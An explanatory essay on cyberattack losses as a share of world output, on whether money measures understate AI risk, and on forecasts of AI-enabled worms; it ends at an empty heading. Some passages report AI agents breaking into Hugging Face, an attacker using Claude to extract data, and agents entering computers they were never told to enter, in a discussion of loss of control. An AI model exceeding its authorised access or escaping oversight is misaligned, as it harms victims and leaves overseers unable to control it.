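# Why the economic cost of cyberattacks may understate the risk from AI

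## Measuring cyber harm as a share of world output

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or damage computers, networks or the data on them. Governments, insurers and economists usually measure the harm in money and often compare it with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. By this measure, even notorious attacks look small. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in June 2017, did damage worth roughly one ten-thousandth of that year's world output.

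AI systems can now do much of the work of a cyberattack, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some economists and insurance researchers infer that the alarm about AI is overdone because cyber losses are a small percentage of world GDP. Their critics reply that money is the wrong measure of the worst harms, especially losing control of AI systems or of the machines those systems can reach. Much of the dispute is about what loss figures include.

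### Attacks and the part AI plays in them

Official definitions differ on how much harm an event must do to count as a cyberattack. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers any attempt to gain unauthorised access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reserves the term for acts that seriously compromise national security, stability or economic prosperity. Many events meet the first definition but not the second. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, draws on a British government survey in which 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Only about 16% of those businesses reported any bad outcome.

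An AI-enabled cyberattack is one in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work, whether people direct it or it acts on its own. An attacker typically has to choose a target, find a weakness in its software, write code to exploit it, and move through the network to whatever is worth stealing or breaking. AI can help with several of these steps. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an attacker used Anthropic's model Claude to search a victim's databases, extract data and sort the findings by their intelligence value.

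Helping with an attack is easier than carrying one out from start to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that fully autonomous attacks were still limited. According to TechInformed's account of the report, AI agents lost track of where they were in an operation and failed to recover from simple errors. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which showed that the finding was already out of date. Lyptus Research, quoted in Noahpinion's *Roundup #80*, measured hacking tasks by the hours a human expert would need, and found that the length of task AI systems complete half the time had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months on the data from 2024 onward. For the best models of early 2026, that length was about three hours.

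### What goes into a loss figure

Economic loss is the money value of damage, disruption and recovery, whether or not insurance covers it. Suppose that ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, infects a manufacturer's computers. The firm may pay the ransom, and it hires consultants to clean its machines. While the factory stands idle, customers go elsewhere, and a supplier that depended on the firm's orders loses business. The next year, the firm buys better protection. Lukosiute and colleagues sort costs like these into four groups.

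| Type of cost | What it covers | In their yearly total? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Money that reaches criminals through theft, scams or ransoms | Yes |
| Response | Investigators, repairs, new equipment, legal fees, fines | Yes |
| Defence | Staff and products meant to prevent attacks | Yes |
| Indirect | Interrupted business, lost public services, death and lost quality of life, damaged reputation, stolen intellectual property, lost trust | No |

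Their total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes online fraud, some of which involves no break-in. They leave out indirect costs because estimating them takes more subjective judgement. However, the British survey behind their business figure includes some idle staff time, which they define as an indirect cost.

Other economists have counted a wider range of losses. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. It stressed that damage can spread from the first target to other firms, especially when the target runs critical infrastructure. So two people can agree about what happened in every cyberattack and still give very different costs, because they count different losses.

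### From a loss to a share of output

GDP is a flow, the amount produced per year. Wealth is a stock, the buildings, machines and savings that exist at a given moment. If a household that earns $50,000 a year loses an uninsured $5,000 car, its loss equals a tenth of a year's income, although its income the next year may not change. Economists make the same kind of comparison when they express disaster losses as a share of GDP, so the loss need not be a reduction in GDP itself.

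The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's national accounts, does not adjust GDP for destroyed property. A wrecked factory lowers GDP only to the extent that it reduces later production, and rebuilding it counts as investment. A ransom payment may not lower GDP at all, since it moves money from victim to criminal and need not reduce production. The economists Hallegatte and Vogt-Schilb point out that an asset's value is by definition the present value of what it will produce. Adding the price of a ruined machine to all the output it would have yielded therefore counts the same loss twice.

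The conversion itself is one division:

share of GDP = economic loss ÷ one year's output

The usual estimate of the loss from NotPetya is $10 billion. The World Bank puts world output in 2017, the year of the attack, at about $82 trillion, so the loss was about 0.012% of that year's output, or roughly what the world economy produced in an hour. The GovAI total of $500 billion is about 0.45% of output in 2024, which was about $111.7 trillion according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. Earlier work also measured cyber harm this way. *The Cost of Cybercrime* (Gross, 2018) reported an estimate by the security firm McAfee and a Washington think tank of $600 billion a year, which they gave as 0.8% of world GDP.

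Cyber harm is hard to express as a share of world output because the losses themselves are hard to estimate. When the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, it cited only "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The Council on Foreign Relations' review of 2017 gave a total of $1.2 billion for the companies that had disclosed losses by then, and warned that the real costs were probably much higher. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker who studies past cyber losses, re-examined the case for the Irregular Warfare Initiative in 2026. He could trace about $4.9 billion of the $10 billion to particular victims, including the drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and the shipping line Maersk.

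Measuring harm in money also gives more weight to victims who own more. Johansmeyer cites a finding by the security firm ESET that 75% of NotPetya infections were in Ukraine, though Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) gave ESET's figure as 80% of the damage. Yet Johansmeyer attributes at most $560 million of the loss to Ukraine, under 6% of the total. Most of the traceable losses fell on large Western companies, whose operations were expensive to interrupt and who had a duty to tell their shareholders.

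A cyberattack that is negligible as a share of world output can also be serious for the country it targets. Johansmeyer cites a proposal by insurance scholars that a single cyber event is severe when it costs between 0.2% and 2% of GDP, and he finds that NotPetya's effect on Russia fell far short of that range. But a loss of $560 million exceeds 0.2% of GDP in any country that produces less than $280 billion a year, and Ukraine produced well under half that in 2017.

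### Possible, fatal and permanent harms

All these figures are meant to measure realised loss, the harm that has already happened. This is easily confused with exposure, the amount that could be lost. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published three models of global cyber costs, with results from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that these should not be read as yearly losses, because two of the models include no probability of an attack, and one of those counts every asset, including cornfields, as vulnerable.

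Realised losses can also mislead in the other direction, understating the expected cost, when much of it comes from tail risk, the risk of events far larger than the usual ones. Suppose that attacks cost $1 billion in 99 years out of 100 and $1 trillion in the remaining one. The expected cost is then about $11 billion a year, but a twenty-year record would miss the $1 trillion year about four times in five, and its average would then be $1 billion. Cyber losses do seem to be lopsided in this way, at least on a small scale. The British survey implies that a business that notices any attacks faces about twenty a year, yet Lukosiute and colleagues set its yearly loss at only three times the cost of the worst attack, because they assume that the worst attack causes much of the damage.

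A cost estimate can include deaths by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $10 million. This doesn't mean that any of them would accept $10 million to die. The method starts from small risks spread over many people, and its results become much harder to interpret when the risk is large or when everyone faces it at once.

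Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers define its boundaries differently. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many definitions and found disagreement over whether people could regain control afterwards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves that question open, whereas other documents describe a situation with no clear way to regain control. According to ASIS International, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treats loss of control as still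 hypothetical and warns that regaining control could be expensive or impossible.

That disagreement is about reversibility, meaning how fully and how quickly people can undo the damage from an event. Stix and colleagues rank scenarios by severity, which depends on how many people suffer and how badly, and separately by persistence, which is how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun. Persistence is similar to reversibility but not the same, since engineers may stop an attack within an hour and still never recover the data it destroyed.

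The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cyberattacks under malicious use, but lists loss of control under malfunctions. A single incident can be both. An AI agent that breaks into a computer nobody told it to enter has carried out a cyberattack and has also escaped human control, even if only temporarily.

### Three claims against the money measure, and the case for it

The argument that economic cost understates the risk from AI is really three claims, and they stand or fall on different evidence.

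One claim is that monetary estimates undercount harms that have already happened. When NotPetya halted production at Merck, the company had to borrow vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cancer, from the US emergency stockpile. Merck's accounts include the lost sales but not the smaller stockpile. The GovAI total also leaves out deaths and suspended public services. Testing the claim requires counting such harms and pricing them where possible, but they may add little to the total. At $10 million each, a thousand deaths add $10 billion, or another 0.01% of world output. A critic who finds that percentage absurd is objecting to the use of world output as the scale, rather than to undercounting.

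The next claim is that realised losses are weak evidence of the harms an event made possible. Lukosiute and colleagues mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign whose operators kept their access to American infrastructure networks for up to five years before anyone noticed. Such an intruder may cost a network's owner almost nothing until discovered. The relevant evidence is what the intruder could have done with that access and how likely that was, and a total of past costs includes neither. But possible harms are easy to imagine, and without some estimate of their probability, the claim could justify any amount of worry.

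The last claim is that some harms, such as a permanent loss of control, have no sensible price, because compensation and repair require people who are still in charge of their affairs. Data on losses cannot confirm or refute this claim, because it is about valuation. Supporting it requires a philosophical argument about what prices mean and, for practical purposes, evidence that a permanent loss of control could happen. Someone could accept that published totals omit deaths and still consider permanent loss of control far-fetched.

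Defenders of measuring cyber harm in money argue that a common unit lets a government compare ransomware with hurricanes or ordinary fraud, and so decide where additional money would do the most good. It also makes people spell out vague fears, which is why the economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026), asks those worried about AI to state their fears as a share of GDP. Expressing losses this way also helps expose exaggerated estimates. Lukosiute and colleagues reject $22.5 trillion as a yearly loss partly because it would be about 22% of world output, and no economy could lose that much every year without anyone noticing. They also argue that companies and governments cannot sensibly decide how large an AI-driven increase in cybercrime should trigger new safeguards until they know roughly what cybercrime costs today, and even an estimate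 of the right order of magnitude would help.

Johansmeyer writes that the world absorbed NotPetya easily and that victims outside the conflict between Russia and Ukraine made no meaningful public response, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a hidden catastrophe. Decisions about preventing disasters also imply a price, even when nobody states one. A government that spends $1 billion to lower the chance of a disaster, but declines to spend $100 billion, has put limits on what avoiding that disaster is worth to it.

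## The historical record of cyber losses compared with natural disasters

Johansmeyer, who thinks the world absorbed NotPetya easily, considers even the worst cyber events manageable because they have cost far less than natural disasters. He listed the most expensive cyber events since 1998 and compared their total cost with that of hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural disasters.

### A list of cyber catastrophes

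Munich Re and Swiss Re, the two largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), have half a century of data on losses from natural disasters. Nobody had compiled similar data for cyberattacks until Johansmeyer (2024) did so in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*. He used to run a service that estimates what large disasters cost the insurance industry, and he adapted the industry's definition of a catastrophe, an expensive event that hits many policyholders at once. His list includes cyber events that affected a significant number of companies and caused at least $800 million in economic losses in 2023 dollars, with older losses adjusted for inflation at 3% a year. He explains that a $1 billion threshold would have removed two events from an already short list.

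One researcher found 21 cyber events, which together cost $310.4 billion. Swiss Re puts the losses from natural disasters between 1998 and 2021 at about $4.3 trillion, nearly 14 times as much. He estimates that WannaCry, ransomware that reached computers in around 150 countries in May 2017, cost $4 billion. Hurricane Ian cost about $100 billion, mostly in Florida and the Carolinas. NotPetya, another 2017 attack, ranks far below the two most expensive events on his list, SoBig and MyDoom, malicious programs from 2003 and 2004 that cost more than $65 billion each.

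The comparison with natural disasters came from James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, which CSIS published in 2020, he reserved the word "catastrophe" for events with "damaging mass effect, including casualties and destruction", and concluded that no cyberattack had ever qualified. Johansmeyer, who requires neither deaths nor physical damage, counts a couple of dozen fairly cheap catastrophes, but both researchers think the fear of cyber catastrophe is out of proportion.

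Johansmeyer has since added four events from 2023 and 2024 to the list, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*: a mass theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, attacks on the American medical-payments firm Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software supplier CDK, and the worldwide computer crash that followed an error at the security company CrowdStrike. The crash wasn't an attack, but he included it because its economic effects were similar. He updated the figures in a talk at Columbia University in January 2026, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, and in a journal article, *Rewriting History* (2026).

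| Version | Cyber events | Total cyber loss since 1998 | Natural disasters, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article, April 2024 | 21 | $310.4 billion (2023 dollars) | About $4.3 trillion, 1998–2021 |
| Update, 2024 | 25 | $326.4 billion (2024 dollars) | None given |
| Columbia talk, January 2026 | None given | About $350 billion | $635.8 billion in 2024 alone |
| Journal article, 2026 | 24 | About $356 billion (2025 dollars) | $320 billion in 2024 alone |

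The new events account for only about $5 billion of the increase. The rest comes from the inflation adjustment and changes to the older entries. The figures for natural disasters changed more, with the talk and the article differing by a factor of two for the same year. This affects his claim that a single year of natural disasters often costs more than all cyber catastrophes since 1998 combined. By the article's figure, natural disasters in 2024 cost slightly less than that total.

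The cyber losses are small relative to world output. Spread over 27 years, the $356 billion total is about $13 billion a year, or 0.012% of world output in 2025. Losses in the worst year, 2003, were about $132 billion in 2025 dollars, or 0.12% of that output. Johansmeyer calculates that 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004, and no event since 2009 has been as costly as the average one on the list. He infers that governments should hesitate before promising to cover insurers' losses from a cyber catastrophe, and that more of the effort now spent on preventing attacks should go into recovering from them.

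### Why cyber damage is easier to undo

Johansmeyer attributes the gap to reversibility, using two power cuts as an example. In 2015, hackers attacked the Ukrainian grid and left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours. In 2021, Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without it for more than a week. Measured in person-hours, the Louisiana outage was over 130 times as large. The attack in Ukraine left the poles and wires standing, whereas Ida destroyed more than 22,000 poles, 26,000 spans of wire and 5,261 transformers. Crews had to travel to each break and replace the equipment. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, adds that crews may have to clear debris before they can reach the damage.

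Unlike a hurricane, the WannaCry ransomware had an off switch. According to CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017), a 22-year-old British researcher found it by accident and halted the spread. Victims had paid less than $100,000 in ransom by then, and a security executive expected most of them to rebuild their systems from backups instead. Johansmeyer made the same argument about reversibility in war in an earlier paper, *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*. It contrasts the short-lived effects of the 2021 cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, with those of a missile strike on a wind farm.

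Lewis also suggests that quick repair has capped what a cyberattack can cost. The two power cuts show only that people can quickly undo an attack that leaves the equipment intact, and an attacker may destroy equipment. Joe Weiss, an engineer who specialises in industrial control systems, raised this objection to Lewis's argument in Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report "Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe"* (2020). Weiss agrees that recovery is fast when nothing breaks, as in the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. Recovery is slower when large transformers, generators or motors break, because replacements take so long to arrive. Malicious software has already destroyed machines. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, wrecked more than 1,000 centrifuges. No cyberattack has yet caused physical damage on the scale of a hurricane, though researchers have modelled a blackout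 caused by one that does.

### The $3.5 trillion scenario

Insurers have tried to estimate losses far larger than any on Johansmeyer's list. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a hypothetical attack on a major financial payments system. They estimated that the attack would cost the world $3.5 trillion in lost GDP over five years. This figure is a weighted average across three levels of severity, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

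Johansmeyer does not find this believable. One event would have to cost more than ten times as much as all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years combined, and more than 80% of what natural disasters cost over almost the same period. He thinks preparing for such an event would divert money and attention from more likely problems. In the 2026 article, he concedes that the method may have some merit, but says the modellers have so little past data that they have to extrapolate too far.

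However, Lloyd's gave the $3.5 trillion attack only about a 4% chance of happening within five years, counting all three versions. The expected loss is therefore $140 billion over five years, or $28 billion a year. That is roughly twice Johansmeyer's historical average, a much smaller gap than the one between the headline figures. If Lloyd's odds were right, about 82% of 25-year periods would pass without such an attack. The same announcement also calls the mildest version a one-in-30-year event, which implies a much higher rate, but even at that rate more than a third of 25-year periods would pass without one. The absence of a $3.5 trillion attack since 1998 is therefore very weak evidence against the scenario.

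Models of cyber disasters disagree widely. A Lloyd's study estimated that a hack of a cloud provider, a company that runs other firms' computing, would cause average losses of $4.6 billion to $53 billion worldwide, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017). *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, by the insurance economist Eling, estimates that a long cloud outage would cost the United States at most $1.26 billion.

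Eling's work is the best independent support for Johansmeyer's conclusion. He and two colleagues used one model to estimate the losses from six much-discussed disaster scenarios. The model traces how a stoppage in one industry cuts output in the industries that depend on it, and how fast each recovers. The largest loss, from an attack on hospitals, was $62 billion, or 0.3% of American GDP, about half the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But the lowest estimate for the same attack was $6.2 billion, largely because of different assumptions about how quickly the hospitals would recover. Eling also rejects Johansmeyer's method. He considers it nearly impossible to estimate extreme cyber losses from past events alone, because attackers' tools change quickly and victims often hide what happened.

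### How good the loss figures are

WannaCry is a typical example of how much estimates of cyber losses vary. Within days of the attack, according to CBS News, the risk-modelling firm Cyence put the cost at $4 billion, while others expected hundreds of millions. By July 2017, Insurance Journal gave Cyence's figure as $8 billion, which Eling also uses. Yet Johansmeyer's 2026 table has $4 billion as both the lowest and the highest estimate. Cyence's early figure for NotPetya was $850 million, less than a tenth of the $10 billion on his list. Doubling the cost of WannaCry would add only about 1.5% to his total, so the disagreement hardly affects the comparison with natural disasters. It matters more for recent trends, which are based on a handful of events.

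*Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review from the chief economist of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found similar problems across the field. The average cost of an incident in the United States ranged from $394,000 to $19.9 million across the commercial databases it compared, and a few extreme cases pulled the averages up. CISA also warned that security vendors have an incentive to overstate the dangers their products detect. But the review found that cyber losses were well below those from other business risks, such as fraud and faulty products, which is consistent with Johansmeyer's account.

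Johansmeyer acknowledges that many of his sources are popular articles ranking the worst computer viruses, which give no method and probably copy from one another. For the three largest entries, SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, which make up just over half of his total, he chose figures at or near those of mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. He says that if the estimates are too high, his argument is stronger, because the true losses were even smaller.

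That works for the comparison with natural disasters, but not for the claim that cyber losses have fallen, because inflated early figures would exaggerate the fall. His choices among conflicting estimates also tend to exaggerate it. He usually took a high estimate for the early years, but he chose low figures for two later events. He used $1 billion for MOVEit, where published figures ran from $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion, and $1.7 billion for CrowdStrike rather than $5.4 billion. He has good reasons for the MOVEit figure. The published estimates multiply the number of stolen records by a standard $165. By that method, one small reinsurer would have lost nearly 80% of a year's premiums, and insurers told him that the whole event had cost less than $1 billion. Even with the higher figures for both events, losses since 2009 would be about $43 billion, against $293 billion for 1998 to 2004.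 Some of the fall is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Losses outside the comparison

Johansmeyer's total excludes attacks that had a single corporate victim, such as the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion, and the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Including a few cases like these would barely change the total.

Including ordinary cybercrime would completely change the comparison between cyber losses and natural disasters. GovAI's estimate of $500 billion a year is more than Johansmeyer's 27-year total for large cyber events, and more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024. This comparison isn't fair either, since GovAI counts online fraud and spending on protection, whereas disaster losses exclude protection such as flood walls. Johansmeyer's conclusion applies only to large cyber events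 that hit many companies at once.

Some of the entries also look incomplete. The $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare is the top of a range for what the attack would cost UnitedHealth, the company's owner, in 2024. It excludes the losses of pharmacies and clinics that relied on Change Healthcare for payment.

Financial losses barely reflect the harm done by espionage. Spies exploited network-management software from SolarWinds, which nearly 30,000 organisations used, including American federal agencies. In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, Johansmeyer puts the economic impact at under $200 million, too low for the attack to make his list, but calls the consequences for national security devastating. He concedes that economic impact should be only one of several measures of an attack's severity, which means that a low total can't by itself establish how much an attack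 mattered.

### Attackers who behave differently

Lewis's reasons for expecting no catastrophe have little to do with past costs. He argues that the states able to cause one, chiefly Russia and China, hold back because they fear massive retaliation. Skilled criminals, he says, see no money in causing one, and most other groups lack the skill. He adds that modern economies are hard to cripple, and that planners before the Second World War wrongly expected bombing to break civilian morale and production.

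All but the last of these are facts about the attackers, and AI could change them. Skill is the clearest case. In Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the analyst Matthew Berninger, who used to break into companies' networks for work, describes stopping to look up unfamiliar technologies and programming languages. Language models make those lookups faster. If an attacker who managed ten attacks a week can manage a hundred, he says, the result starts to resemble the many simultaneous losses that insurers fear. Motive could change too. An AI system acting on its own might not want money or fear retaliation, and Johansmeyer's list includes no such attacker.

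The same insurance analysts consulted two leading modelling firms, Cyence and CyberCube. Both expected AI to make existing kinds of attack more frequent and more severe, but neither thought that companies depended on any AI product so heavily that its failure would disable many of them at once. However, catastrophe models use attack frequency as an input, and in 2026 the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* suggested that actuaries reconsider that input.

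Whether damage can be reversed also depends on what the attacker does next. After a hurricane passes, nobody tries to stop the repairs. Johansmeyer makes a similar assumption about cyberattacks when he writes, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, that recovery often comes quickly "after an operation is finished". His example is an American operation against the Islamic State's online activity, which succeeded only until the Americans stopped.

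Suppose that the attacker doesn't stop. Each day engineers restore a share *r* of the broken machines, and the attacker disables a share *a* of the working ones. The outage settles at the level where the two flows are equal:

share of machines out of action = a ÷ (a + r)

If engineers restore 20% of the broken machines each day and the attacker disables 5% of the working ones, a fifth of all the machines stay down for as long as the attack lasts. Once the attack ends, the same repair rate leaves fewer than 1% of those machines broken after three weeks.

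So far, the evidence from wars favours Johansmeyer. Hackers attacked the Ukrainian grid several times in 2015 and 2016 without lasting effect. Johansmeyer (2023), in *Is the Fear of Cyberwar Worse Than Cyberwar Itself?*, points out that when Russia attacked websites during its 2008 war with Georgia, the average disruption lasted two hours and 15 minutes. He also found that cyber operations made little difference in the war in Ukraine. These attackers had state backing and strong reasons to persist. To cause more lasting damage, an AI attacker would have to find new ways in as fast as defenders closed the old ones, and the defenders would also have AI.

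Jess Fung, who heads cyber analytics at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, sees a different problem with reversibility. In the Actuarial Review article, she cites a case in which ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. She says OpenAI could stop the claim from appearing but couldn't erase it from its data. This was a malfunction rather than an attack, and the harm was far smaller than a systemic loss. The problem is worse for stolen secrets, because restoring data from a backup doesn't make it secret again.

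Johansmeyer's general reply to his critics is that people imagine the worst when they have no history to check it against. One insurance professional traced his own view of cyber risk to "probably watching too many movies". Johansmeyer also thinks exaggeration does harm, because reinsurers who fear cyberwar set aside more capital and offer less cover, which leaves their customers with less money for repairs after an attack. He thinks that, on scale alone, the disaster insurers keep expecting may already have happened, in 2003 or 2004, and that most people have forgotten it.

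In November 2025, War on the Rocks asked Johansmeyer to revisit his 2024 article, and he answered that new data had made the gap "more lopsided". He estimated that the four new cyber events had cost $8 billion to $10 billion over two years, while natural disasters had cost $280 billion in 2023 and $318 billion in 2024. He expects cyber losses to grow as more business depends on computers, but still thinks reversibility limits the damage a single event can do.

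This is a good answer to the claim that a catastrophe is overdue, but a weaker answer to the claim that attackers are changing, because the new data come from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do much less of an attacker's work. In his Columbia talk, Johansmeyer listed two questions for future research: why losses fell so sharply after 2008, and whether the fall can last.

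## Estimates of what AI adds to the yearly cost

Past losses can't show how much AI will add to future ones, so any estimate has to be a forecast. In an August 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked people worried about AI to forecast the increase as a share of GDP. He cited an estimate that the world's yearly cyber costs would rise by $100 billion, or 20%. That increase is about 0.09% of world output, or roughly what the world produces in eight hours.

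Cowen thought the estimate was realistic, though partial, and "rather modest" compared with the anxiety he was seeing. He suggested, at least half in jest, that every expression of despair or anger about AI safety should include a footnote with an estimated percentage of GDP. He expected critics to complain that he was demanding more rigour from them than from others. He answered that people who are really worried should be eager to supply the numbers before anyone asks.

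For cybercrime, this is a fair request. Someone who expects AI to double online fraud should give a bank very different advice from someone who expects a 5% rise, but the two may not notice that they disagree if both just call the problem serious. However, the $100 billion estimate covers only cyber costs, while the footnote would apply to every fear about AI, including the fear that it will kill everyone, so a person could accept the 0.09% figure and still be frightened of AI for other reasons.

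Cowen's $100 billion may be a threshold for new safeguards rather than a forecast. The same two numbers appear in the GovAI report by Lukosiute and colleagues, which examines how much cybercrime would have to rise to cross the damage thresholds in some AI companies' safety rules. With cybercrime costing $500 billion a year, a 20% rise would add $100 billion. The report leaves the question of how much AI will actually add to later research. If Cowen's estimate comes from this calculation, it describes an increase large enough to call for new safeguards, so it is a poor reason to be less worried.

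Cowen has also challenged people worried about AI to turn their fears into investment advice. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the advice he had heard from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy and also see a real chance that it will cause human extinction, but it is mainly the first belief that matters to an investor. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI.

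His reply was about investments, but it also applies to GDP. Someone who expects an AI boom with a 10% chance of extinction will predict higher output for the 2030s, if humanity survives, than someone who thinks AI is a bubble. Cowen could answer that the 10% belongs in the footnote, but it is a probability, and turning it into a cost requires a price for human extinction, which economists have struggled to agree on.

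### Where the $500 billion comes from

A rise of 20% means little without a baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the world, which ran from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. They then built their own total from three sources:

- A British government survey of businesses, scaled up to the whole world, gave about $200 billion for theft, ransoms and the cost of responding to attacks.
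- An American academic survey of individuals, scaled up in the same way, gave another $200 billion in stolen money.
- Figures for global spending on cybersecurity added about $100 billion for defence.

They preferred large surveys to crime reports, which miss many victims, and to economic models of the whole world, which need stronger assumptions. But the method extrapolates from two rich countries to the rest of the world. If companies in poorer countries lose a larger share of their income to cybercrime than British companies do, the total is too low. The team asks for comparable data from more countries.

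The choice of crimes affects the total as much as the choice of data does. The US National Academies divide cybercrime into six categories, and the GovAI team counts two of them: attacks on machines and data, and older crimes, mainly fraud, that criminals now commit with the help of technology. They argue that fraud belongs in the total partly because thieves often use personal data from hacked companies to commit it. They leave out the other four categories, whose costs are harder to measure. State espionage counts as cybercrime under their definition, but the total excludes indirect costs such as the value of stolen intellectual property. If a spy copies the plans for a new aircraft, the total therefore includes little beyond the cost of cleaning up the network.

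Some published figures are much larger. Fox (2026), in *Cybercrime Is The World's Third-Largest Economy. AI Attacks And Defends*, on the website of the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures, repeats a popular comparison between cybercrime and national economies. The comparison treats losses as if they were output. To rank third, behind the United States and China, cybercrime would have to exceed Germany's output of around $5 trillion a year. Cybersecurity Ventures had earlier predicted that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025, assuming that costs would grow by 15% a year. That projection is not comparable with GovAI's figure, because it includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

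The dollar value of a 20% rise depends on the baseline. It would be $2.1 trillion, or almost 2% of world output, on a baseline of $10.5 trillion, but about $4 billion on the nearly $21 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2025.

Waiting a few years would not settle who was right either, because GovAI's confidence interval is so wide that a rise from $500 billion to $600 billion would go undetected. GovAI acknowledges this and suggests watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud operations hire. It also thinks AI could end up reducing the cost of cybercrime, since defenders can use it too.

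### A survey about AI-built worms

Two of the same researchers, Halstead and Righetti, studied computer worms in detail in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. The paper focuses on worms that destroy or lock data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did.

They argue that the hardest part of building such a worm is writing what they call an elite exploit, which is code that breaks into widely used software remotely, gains extensive control of the machine, and doesn't need the victim to click on anything. Their main evidence is the 2017 attacks. In April of that year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Building the rest of each worm was fairly easy once the exploits were public, and within two months other people had used them in both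 WannaCry and NotPetya.

This may help to explain why Johansmeyer found such large losses before 2005 and such small ones since. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005. Software then became more secure, and most major attacks since have come from states. If that is why losses fell, the lower losses depend on a shortage of hacking skill, which AI could end.

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, to estimate the danger. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents, who read a draft of the report and then estimated the risk in two situations. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of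 moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time, to develop an elite exploit within three months. Respondents were to assume that the AI models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

In the second situation, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would do $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The expected damage from all such worms rose between two and five times, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti also built their own simple model, which multiplies how many attackers are capable, how many are willing and how much damage they would do. It counts only the first major worm of the year and gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

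These results support Cowen more than one might expect. Even when respondents imagined thousands of ordinary hackers with unrestricted AI, the yearly damage they expected was probably still below 0.1% of world output. But that figure is an average that includes many years without a major worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry could have done around $100 billion of damage if its creators had not left in the off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and that NotPetya could have done as much if its creators had not tried to confine it to Ukraine. One worm of that size would cost as much as the whole yearly increase that Cowen found modest.

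The survey was a small pilot whose respondents had all read the same draft, so their agreement on the size of the risk is weaker evidence than it looks. They disagreed widely about the details, especially how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level hackers are. Most thought that safeguards on the models and four months of early access for defenders would each reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough.

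The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti think the condition in their survey had not been met when they wrote, because the public had no version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability would meet it, and they write that the median forecasts "now appear conservative."

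### Cybercrime and catastrophe in the same forecast

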